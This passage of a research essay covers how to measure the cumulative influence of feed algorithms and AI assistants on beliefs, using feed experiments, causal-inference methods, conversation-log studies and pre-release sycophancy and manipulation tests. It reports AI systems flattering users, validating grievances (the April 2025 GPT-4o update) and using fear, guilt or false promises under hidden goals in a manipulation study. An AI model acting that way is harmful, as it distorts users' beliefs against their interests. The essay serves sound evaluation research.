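| Started on chronological feed | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Started on algorithmic feed | 22.4% | 23.4% |

The top row is the addition test and the bottom row is the removal test. Everyone in the bottom row had been using the algorithm before the experiment. If it had already changed their opinions and the change lasted, both groups in that row would still show it, and the difference between them would be close to zero. The top-left group, the only one that neither started on the algorithm nor was assigned to it, has the lowest figure. It was also lowest on the measure of Republican priorities, at 37.8%, compared with 42.5% to 44.3% in the other three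 groups.

Only comparisons along a row are between randomly assigned groups, because people had chosen their own starting feed. The gap between 19.6% and 22.4% could therefore reflect differences between people who choose a chronological feed and those who don't. Some people in the top row had probably used the algorithm before, since it was the default. If it had a lasting influence on them, the addition test may underestimate its effect on someone who has never used it.

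A removal test is still useful to a regulator who wants to know what would happen in the next few weeks if a platform turned off its algorithm, but it can't show what the algorithm has already done.

### The accounts people kept

Most of the persuasion experiments with follow-ups implied half-lives of three to five weeks. With a half-life of four weeks, seven weeks without the algorithm would remove about 70% of an earlier shift. If established users had previously shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, the index should have fallen by about 0.09. The removal test also rules out a fall of that size, so either these opinions fade unusually slowly or something kept renewing them.

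Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, used separate data from before Twitter became X and also found that the algorithmic feed gave right-leaning accounts more exposure.

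People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations) but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. They would continue to see those activists' posts if they went back to the chronological feed. In chronological feeds recorded at the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change which kinds of account people followed.

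If this explanation is right, the accounts that the algorithm had led people to follow kept influencing them after it was turned off, so turning it off was not a true washout.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, and only 599 recorded their feeds at the end. The researchers also didn't randomise whom people followed, so some people may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. A more direct test would take people off the algorithm and, for a random half of them, hide posts from accounts they had followed while using it. If those accounts sustain the shift, opinions should move back further in that half.

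### The Meta experiments

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

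Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the algorithm on but changed its ranking. For three months, they reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36.2% of what users saw, down from 53.7%. Across 23,377 participants, they found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

Both were removal tests on people who already had a network of friends and pages, so their results are consistent with either a lasting influence or none. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one in the X addition test.

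Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it to minimise ethical concerns. Other researchers will often face the same choice, since removing a suspected harm is easier to justify than adding one. Unfortunately, tests that remove a suspected harm are more likely to miss lasting influence. The X experiment partly avoided the problem by using two settings that any user could already choose.

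### Different platforms, years and users

Perhaps Facebook's algorithm in 2020 had less political influence than X's in 2023. X had a new owner and an unusually political audience, and Facebook's users may have had firmer opinions during a presidential election. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the two sets of results complementary and attributes the difference to how the platforms work.

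Differences between platforms or years could explain why one algorithm had an effect and the other didn't, but not the asymmetry between adding and removing the algorithm on X, where both tests ran during the same weeks. The Meta experiments didn't test adding the algorithm, so they can't show whether Facebook's would have had a similar asymmetry.

Differences between users could explain the asymmetry within X. Of the people who started on the chronological feed, 63% had a college education, compared with 56% of the others, and they were more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the feed people choose and how they react to its content.

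A two-stage experiment would deal with this objection. Researchers could move people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and, several weeks later, randomly switch half of them back. The addition and removal tests would then involve the same kind of people.

### Reranking feeds through a browser

Some removal tests do show an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users run a browser extension for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

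People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Reducing and increasing exposure had nearly equal and opposite effects, unlike the changes in the two tests on X's own settings.

One reason may be that the extension moved hostile posts down the feed regardless of who wrote them, so the accounts people already followed couldn't keep supplying them. Another is that feelings towards a party may respond quickly to what someone has just read and fade just as quickly. The final survey came only a day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the effects lasted.

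Counting the posts that the extension moved would overstate the change in what people saw. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day, but most of these would probably never have appeared on the screen. Participants saw only about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile or antidemocratic before the changes began.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added posts from credible news organisations. The analysis covered 9,386 people. On average across the five algorithms, an index of hostility between parties was 0.027 standard deviations lower than with the platforms' own rankings. The gap between people's feelings towards their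 own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100.

This effect is small, and it was one of ten primary outcomes. If the ten were independent and none had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The estimates for all five algorithms pointed in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. The extension did not change feeds on phones, so changing the ranking everywhere might have a larger effect.

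Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for the effects to level off, because users typically take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. The effect they found was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found in ten days. The two experiments changed different content and measured feelings differently, so this comparison doesn't rule out that influence accumulates over time.

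### Keeping a long-run unexposed group

Once a feature is popular, few people who have never used it are left to compare with those who have. A platform can avoid this problem by withholding the feature from a random group of users from the start. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the posts that reached these users in 2020 with those that reached users with personalised ranking. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The study measured exposure, not opinions, but a survey of both groups could have measured how four years of ranking affected their opinions.

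Even the group without the algorithm was partly exposed to it, because its members saw posts shared by people who had it. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are. Twitter also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its algorithm, so the treatment changed over the years.

Facebook has run a similar experiment with advertising since 2013, described in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025). The company permanently assigns 0.5% of new users to a newsfeed without ads. New users continually enter both groups, so researchers can compare the effects of short and long exposure. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,083 people whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a payment, and found no significant difference between the groups in the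 amount they would need.

However, among people who saw the survey invitation, 3.1% of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. The researchers weighted the answers to make them more representative, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

### Three rules for testing an assistant

Suppose a developer gives a less sycophantic assistant to a random half of its established users and, six weeks later, finds no difference between the two halves in how much users blame a brother for a quarrel. A user's assistant might already have a memory describing the brother as manipulative. The user might also have written an instruction telling the assistant to be supportive, or added a website about toxic families as a source. The new version would still use all of these, so this result would not show that the old version was harmless.

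The developer should therefore test new users as well as established ones, and assign new users to a version before their first conversation. Results from established users can't replace results from new ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's article, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the X experiment provides no information about people who are new to the platform. New users may differ from people who joined years earlier, so a gap between the two groups' results would not by itself prove that past influence had lasted.

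It should also keep a long-run unexposed group, although an assistant has no obvious equivalent of a chronological feed. One option is to withhold a single feature, such as memory between conversations, from a small random share of new accounts. For a service with ten million users, a 0.5% share is 50,000 people. If 3% of them answer a survey, the margin of error is about 0.05 standard deviations, provided the comparison group is much larger. That is precise enough to detect the eventual shift of 0.21 in the running example with a seven-day half-life. The group should still receive safety fixes.

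Finally, the developer should record what users change in their settings, memory and sources, and when. It could then switch established users to the less sycophantic version and, with their consent, hide the memories formed under the old version for a random half. If people blame the brother less only when those memories are hidden, the memories were probably sustaining the effect. If hiding them makes no difference, the belief may persist without them, or the old version may never have influenced it. The comparison among new users would help distinguish these two explanations.

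## Using records of ordinary use when no trial is possible

A developer can randomly assign users to versions of its assistant, but outside researchers usually can't, and nobody can randomise past use. Researchers can still use chat logs, feed histories and surveys to compare people who saw many nudges with people who saw few. But people's beliefs affect what they see. A user who is already furious with a brother asks about him more often and words the questions in a way that invites agreement. Heavy exposure could be a cause of the anger, a result of it, or both.

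### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Suppose 2,000 people are each quarrelling with a brother, and half of them happen to use an assistant heavily in the first week. By the end of that week, 60% of the heavy users are angry, compared with 20% of the light users. Anger then increases use, so in the second week 80% of angry people use the assistant heavily, compared with 20% of calm people.

Afterwards, everyone rates how much they blame the brother, from 0 to 100. The average is 20 for people who were calm and used the assistant lightly in the second week. Being angry adds 40 points, and heavy use in the second week adds 10.

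In this invented case we can work out the true effect. If everyone used the assistant heavily in both weeks, 60% would be angry, with an average rating of 70, and 40% would be calm, with an average of 30. The overall average would be 54. If everyone used it lightly, the average would be 28, so two weeks of heavy use add 26 points.

A researcher sees only the use that people chose. The table shows the 1,240 people who kept to the same level in both weeks.

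| Use in both weeks | Mood after week 1 | People | Average blame | Chance of that use in week 2, given mood | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Angry | 480 | 70 | 80% | 1.25 | 600 |
| Heavy | Calm | 80 | 30 | 20% | 5 | 400 |
| Light | Angry | 40 | 60 | 20% | 5 | 200 |
| Light | Calm | 640 | 20 | 80% | 1.25 | 800 |

Without adjustment, the heavy users average 64 and the light users 22. This 42-point difference overstates the effect of heavy use, because angry people tended to stay in the heavy group and calm people in the light one.

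The usual remedy is to adjust for anger by comparing angry people with angry people and calm people with calm people. Both comparisons give a difference of 10 points, which is too small because some of the anger came from the first week's use, and the adjustment removes that part of the effect. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a double bind and gives the example of antidepressants. Researchers need to adjust for how depressed a patient is, since that affects whether she keeps taking the drug, but earlier doses have already affected how depressed she is.

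*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that adjustment can also create a new bias. Suppose some people have an old grudge that appears in no record, and we adjust for anger by comparing angry heavy users with angry light users. The light users got angry with little help from the assistant, so many of them probably have such a grudge, while some of the heavy users are angry only because of the assistant. The grudges would make the light users blame the brother more, so the assistant would look less harmful than it is.

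### Weighting by the probability of exposure

*Inverse probability weighting* avoids both problems. The researcher estimates how likely each person was to use the assistant as much as they did, given their mood and earlier use, and weights them by the inverse of that probability. If 80% of angry people and 20% of calm people are heavy users, each angry heavy user counts as 1.25 people and each calm heavy user counts as five.

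After weighting, 60% of the heavy group are angry, the same share that the first week produced. The heavy group's average is 54 and the light group's is 28, which gives the correct difference of 26 points. First-week use needs no weights in this example because it was random, but it would need them in real data.

The researcher can then fit a *marginal structural model*, an equation for the average outcome that each pattern of exposure would produce across the whole population. In this example it is

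average blame = 28 + 16 × (heavy use in week 1) + 10 × (heavy use in week 2)

Confounding of this kind can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people, with the outcome specified for each pattern of exposure. Exposure in both periods lowered the risk of the outcome by 18 percentage points, yet people exposed in both periods had the outcome 12 points more often than people never exposed. Ordinary adjustment reduced that difference to about zero, while weighting recovered the 18-point reduction.

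### What the weights assume

Weighting works only if the researcher has recorded, at every stage, everything that affects both a person's use of the assistant and their later beliefs. For example, a call from the user's mother about something the user's brother said could lead the user to open the assistant and also make them blame the brother more. The chat log would contain the call only if the user mentioned it.

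The records also have to be accurate. Suppose the researcher uses a language model to infer each person's mood from their messages, and it misjudges one person in ten. The weighted estimate in the example would then be 36 points instead of 26, so weighting would remove well under half of the error in the unadjusted figure of 42.

Weighting works only if every kind of person has some chance of each level of use. If all the angry people used the assistant heavily, there would be no angry light users to give extra weight to. If 1% of them used it lightly, each of those light users would count as 100 people, and a few individuals could determine the result.

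A study must also define "heavy use" precisely. An hour with an assistant that remembers a quarrel the user mentioned earlier may have a different effect from an hour with one that doesn't, and an average over both predicts little about either.

With more periods, there are too many patterns of use to estimate separately (six weeks of heavy or light use have 64), so researchers have to simplify. One way is to assume that every week of heavy use adds the same amount. Shinozaki and Suzuki fitted a model of this kind to their cohort and estimated an effect of −9 points in each period, although the true effects were −14 and −4. The total was still right, but it might not have been if the effect of one exposure had depended on the other. Researchers also can't use such a model to test whether the effects of nudges add up, because it assumes that they do.

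### Regression for a mixture of nudges

A measure of heavy use combines exposure to one-sided answers, unearned agreement and everything else the assistant shows the user. Their effects are hard to separate because people who spend more time with an assistant see more of each. Epidemiologists have the same problem with pollutants in blood, because people with high levels of one often have high levels of others, and they have developed regression methods to deal with it.

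*Weighted quantile sum regression* combines all the exposures into one index. Applied to AI, it would sort users into quarters by how many nudges of each kind they saw, score each quarter from 1 to 4, and fit

blame = β₀ + β₁ × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃)

where each q is a user's score for one kind of nudge and each w is the weight of that kind. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Suppose they are 0.5 for one-sided answers, 0.3 for unearned agreements and 0.2 for slanted feed orderings. A user with scores of 4, 2 and 1 has an index of 2.8. If β₁ is 3, users with an index one point higher blame the brother three points more on average.

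The method estimates an overall association and the share, or weight, that each kind of nudge contributes to it. Each weight depends on how much exposure varies between users as well as on how strong the nudge is, so the weights aren't relative potency factors. According to *An overview of methods to address distinct research questions on environmental mixtures*, researchers estimate the weights on one part of the sample and test the resulting index on the rest, which is generally about 60% of the sample.

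No weight can be negative, and β₁ has a single sign, so the method assumes that all the components push the outcome in the same direction. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* calls this assumption "directional homogeneity". Suppose each step up in one-sided answers raises blame by four points, and each step up in posts about reconciliation lowers it by four. If someone moves up a step on both, their blame should not change. But the model can't give the posts a negative weight, so if the two exposures are unrelated, it will give the posts no weight and estimate that the mixture raises blame by four points.

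Researchers can fit the model once for each direction, as described in *The Joint Association Between Multiple Dietary Patterns and Depressive Symptoms in Adults*. That would help with the feed but not with sycophancy, where the outcome should be each user's move towards the side they started on.

*Bayesian kernel machine regression* does without the index. It fits

blame = h(answers, agreements, orderings) + effects of age and other characteristics

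where h is a smooth surface with no shape fixed in advance. The kernel is a formula for how similar two people's exposures are, and the method assumes that people with similar exposures have similar outcomes. The Bayesian part produces a range of plausible surfaces instead of a single one. Kinds of nudge can push in opposite directions, level off or reinforce each other. A researcher could ask, for example, whether going from two to six unearned agreements a week matters more for users who also see many one-sided answers.

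This flexibility requires a lot of data. If very few users see many agreements but few one-sided answers, the range for that combination will be too wide to be useful. The standard method also compares every pair of users, or about 500 billion pairs for a million users, so researchers would have to use a sample.

Neither regression solves the feedback problem. If angry users seek agreement, some of their anger will look like an effect of the agreement in both regressions. Researchers would have to combine the regressions with weighting, or with exposure that users didn't choose.

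### AI as something people are exposed to

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that epidemiologists study AI's effects on health much as they study air pollution. It compares existing experiments to judging a diet by one meal in a laboratory. That seems unfair to the randomised trials that lasted several weeks, but even those are short compared with years of use.

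They distinguish mainly between *personal exposure*, when someone chooses to use an AI tool, and *ambient exposure*, when AI shapes the information and institutions around them. A person who has never opened a chatbot may still have a feed ranked by an algorithm or an insurance claim assessed by one. In the family quarrel, the user's chats are personal exposure. The ranking of both brothers' feeds is ambient, and so is anything the user repeats to a sister from a chat.

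As a group, people who don't use AI are still exposed to its influence. One person's use can also change what their friends see, which breaks the usual assumption that each person's outcome depends only on their own exposure. Both problems could make a comparison of users with non-users understate AI's total effect.

Parikh and colleagues warn against taking the pollution analogy too far. AI may help people, harm them or do both, and moderate use could be beneficial even if extreme use is harmful. An analysis that looks only for harm risks treating ordinary use as a disease. AI exposure also isn't tied to a place, and one update can change it for millions of people at once. Because the system adapts to each user, two people who both use a chatbot every day may receive quite different exposures.

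Parikh and colleagues also object to relying on companies' records because these leave out people who don't use the product. They compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Representative surveys include non-users but lack other information. In one survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. Their proposal is a research agenda and doesn't estimate AI's effect on anyone's health or beliefs.

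### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Companies have far more detailed records of what users see. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

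One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used a tool called Clio to group and summarise similar conversations, so nobody had to read users' chats.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic agreement with what the user already thought, and outright invention was rare.

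These rates leave out most of the nudges that could add up to aggregate influence. The study's scale classes a reply as "mild" if it is merely sycophantic or lets a minor error pass. Forty such replies about a user's brother, spread over forty conversations, would add nothing to the figure for severe cases.

The severe rate is also sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the conversations it labelled severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate". Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

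They also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may never return to say so.

Even a clear statement in a chat can't establish that a belief has changed lastingly. Someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have held the belief for years, or may drop it by the next morning. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't check what the same person wrote a month earlier or later. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell what the person would have believed without Claude.

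Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rise was spread over several months. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have given them fewer technical failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The data can't separate these explanations.

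Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Like Rahman and colleagues' results, this counts against using satisfaction scores as a warning sign.

### A weekend with a sycophantic GPT-4o

A sudden update offers a better comparison, because users don't choose when it arrives. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Its early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

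A researcher could use a *regression discontinuity design*, comparing users' beliefs just before and just after the switch. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that people receive only from the age of 65. People just under and just over 65 should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden jump in an outcome at that age is probably an effect of the treatment. The estimate is biased if something else also changes at the threshold, or if people can manipulate which side they fall on.

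With GPT-4o, the threshold would be a date, and other things changed around the same time. Most users had the full update over a weekend, when people may see more of their families and quarrel with them more. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, so an effect on beliefs might not come from sycophancy. Comparing the change with the same days in other weeks would account for the weekend but not for the other changes in the update.

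The exposure was also short. Suppose the update added one nudge of 0.02 standard deviations a day for three days, with a half-life of seven days. The total shift would be about 0.055 standard deviations, and detecting it would take roughly 5,300 people in each of two groups. A week later, half the shift would remain, and detecting it would take 21,000 people per group. Finding enough people was feasible, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

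A study would have needed to measure beliefs before anyone knew there was a problem. A random panel of users would have had to answer the same questions, for example about a current conflict, in the weeks before 24 April, over that weekend, and several times afterwards. The researcher would also have needed to know when each account switched versions and to have a record of what each person then saw. The safest way to separate heavy from light users would be by how much they chatted in March, because the update itself could have changed how much they chatted in late April.

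OpenAI had an even better opportunity before the launch, when it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. The results looked good on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, but none of these measures what users believe. If the company had also asked people in both groups how sure they were that they were in the right, it could have estimated the update's effect without relying on dates.

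Developers can prepare for the next such update by surveying a standing panel of users and releasing each update to accounts in random order over a few weeks. Accounts still on the old version form a comparison group until they switch. The result would still show only the difference in influence between the two versions.

### Who can see the logs

Measuring drift requires linking one person's conversations over months, which reveals far more about them than a single chat does. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study a whole year. Keeping everything for longer would help researchers but would also increase the damage from any leak. The records also contain private details about people who never agreed to take part, such as a brother whom a user describes quarrelling with.

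Some users donate their own records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Mehta and colleagues' analysis of delusional conversations, also relied on logs from 19 people. The researchers removed identifying details before the analysis and won't release the full logs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, but everyone in the group had reported harm, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

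Asking users to report harm has its own drawbacks. Cha (2026) warns in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that if a system has to learn what harms each person, people from marginalised groups may do most of the work and lose the most privacy.

Companies can study much larger samples, but outsiders have to trust a company's analysis of its own product. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, which lets other developers repeat the method but doesn't let anyone check the original ratings. Parikh and colleagues point out that drug and pollution researchers get independent access to data because governments require companies to report it. They want similar rules for AI, along with independent audits, registries of AI exposure and data access that protects privacy.

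One such form could leave the logs on the company's servers. Users who consent would answer an independent researcher's survey several times, and the company would link their answers to their logs under a code number. The researcher would send the company the analysis to run and receive only the results for large groups. Because the researcher would never see the conversations, an auditor would still need to check a sample of the links and the ratings.

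## Testing a model before release

Developers can use logs and user panels to measure an update's influence only once people are using it. Before release, a developer has the model's outputs and perhaps some paid volunteers. The developer can use the outputs to measure how often the model favours one side and how often it agrees without good reason, and to check whether either happens more over a long conversation or when the model draws on memories of the user.

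### Counting only unwarranted agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses SycoDrift, a test developed at Meta that consists of 3,298 messages from invented users. A grading model first judges each claim in a message, for example as valid, refuted or disputed among experts. It then places the tested model's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for correction and the tested model failed to challenge it. This avoids penalising a model for agreeing with users who are right, as a plain count of agreement would.

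SycoDrift's grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 examples. It has a category for personal experiences that no outsider can check, such as a brother being cold at dinner, so it doesn't have to judge whether they happened. SycoDrift collects only one reply to each message, so it estimates how often a model produces a certain kind of nudge but doesn't measure the cumulative effect of a series of nudges.

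### Scoring a sequence of replies

An evaluator can measure the net direction of a series of replies in five steps:

1. Choose a belief and give it a direction. Here, a positive score means that a reply encourages the user to blame the brother.
2. Write a series of user messages spread over several weeks, and run them with the assistant's memory switched on.
3. Record whether each reply breaks a rule, and how far it leans on a scale from −3 to +3. Zero means that it goes no further than the facts the user has reported.
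4. Add up the leans and compare the total with a limit chosen in advance.
5. Tell the same story from the brother's side and repeat the test.

Suppose the developer rejects any single reply that leans by 3, and any sequence of six replies whose leanings add up to more than 3 in either direction. The table shows an invented sequence.

| Week | What the reply does | Lean | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
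| 1 | Sympathises, and suggests that the brother may have felt cornered | 0 | Pass |
| 2 | Says he may have avoided the subject of money on purpose | +1 | Pass |
| 3 | Lists common signs that a relative is hiding something | +1 | Pass |
| 4 | Explains that distance from family can be healthy | +1 | Pass |
| 5 | Drafts a firm message that doesn't ask for his account | +1 | Pass |
| 6 | Calls it reasonable not to invite him to the wedding | +2 | Pass |
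| Total | | +6 | Sequence fails |

Each reply passes when judged on its own, and might be good advice in another conversation. The sequence fails because no reply after the first week leans the other way, even though the user has reported no new facts about the brother.

One failed sequence is weak evidence that an assistant leans consistently in one direction. If each of its six replies leaned by 1 in a random direction, all six would still lean the same way in one sequence out of 32. The evaluator should therefore run perhaps a hundred sequences about different quarrels and average their totals. For the random assistant, that average would nearly always be within 0.5 of zero.

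The fifth step separates a fixed slant from an echo, which favours whoever is telling the story. Suppose the average total is +6 when the user tells the story and −2 when the brother does, with positive scores still meaning more blame for the brother. The midpoint, +2, is the fixed slant against the brother. The echo is the 4-point difference between each score and that midpoint.

Evaluators can write the user's messages in advance, which gives every model the same test, or have a second language model simulate the user, which lets the messages respond to the model's replies. *BayesBench* (2026) combines the two approaches. A simulated user reveals planned facts about a dispute one at a time, and after each turn the evaluator asks the advising model whether the user was in the wrong. This question is kept out of the conversation, so it can't influence the next reply. Adding such a question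 to the procedure would show whether the model's verdict becomes firmer before its advice does.

### Nudges that change during use

An assistant may behave differently after six weeks with a user than in a test that starts from an empty conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before each SycoDrift message. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a user also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different invented person. A long stretch of neutral analytical text slightly lowered it, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

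Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without each student's history. A memory profile distilled from the history increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1, so a developer can't assume that another company's result for memory applies to its own model. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

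A model's own stated views can also change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after a long task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Grok 4's stated position on political issues changed in 27.2% of cases after it had only read long texts. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng explains that models' positions shifted toward the politics of the texts they read, whether conservative or progressive.

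Asking a model for its opinion may not reveal how its advice will change. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions, such as which tool it chose for a task, in 40% of cases, much more often than it changed its stated position. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing throughout the conversation. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more stable or less so.

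In the running example, every nudge has the same strength, and with a seven-day half-life the shift levels off at 0.21 standard deviations. If weeks of one-sided complaints made the assistant's nudges twice as strong, the shift would approach 0.42. Evaluators should therefore repeat the sequence test with an empty history, a week of history and several weeks of history, each with memory on and off.

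### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

A developer can also test a model on volunteers before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. *Process harm* is the use of tactics meant to bypass a person's reasoning, such as inventing urgency, whether or not they work. *Outcome harm* occurs when the person ends up with a belief or takes an action that is against their interests.

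The nine experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100, learned more and gave their opinion again. A third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The others, split into two groups, chatted with the model for at least five turns. In one group, the model had a hidden goal of promoting one option and instructions not to deceive. In the other, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

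To measure the process, the researchers had a grading model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. To measure outcomes, the researchers compared the opinions and actions of people who talked to the model with those of the card readers. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the promoted one.

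| Topic | Information cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but the three-point difference in switching was not statistically significant. The difference in finance was similar and also not significant, while the difference in health was significant. Some people also acted on their new views. Of those who talked to the manipulative model about investments, 62% put some of a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of card readers.

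People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some other group. The model may have resorted to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that these appeals backfire.

The outcome measure counts any change of mind, including one produced by a sound argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

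The process measure can miss aggregate influence that comes from agreeing with the user. Agreement is not one of its eight tactics, so all six replies about the brother could score zero. The experiments also gave the model a side to promote, so they show what it can do for an operator with an agenda, not what it does when someone asks for help. In artificial conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide, 1.9% of replies contained one of the tactics.

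### How well scores predict belief change

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared automated scores with changes in real people's beliefs. In their experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. For some, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or benign. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

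The researchers then ran existing tools for detecting manipulation on every conversation. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how much the person's beliefs shifted, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached 0.14. Such tools may still be good at finding process harm, the purpose of most of them. But a developer can't cite a lower manipulation score as evidence that a model changes people's beliefs less.

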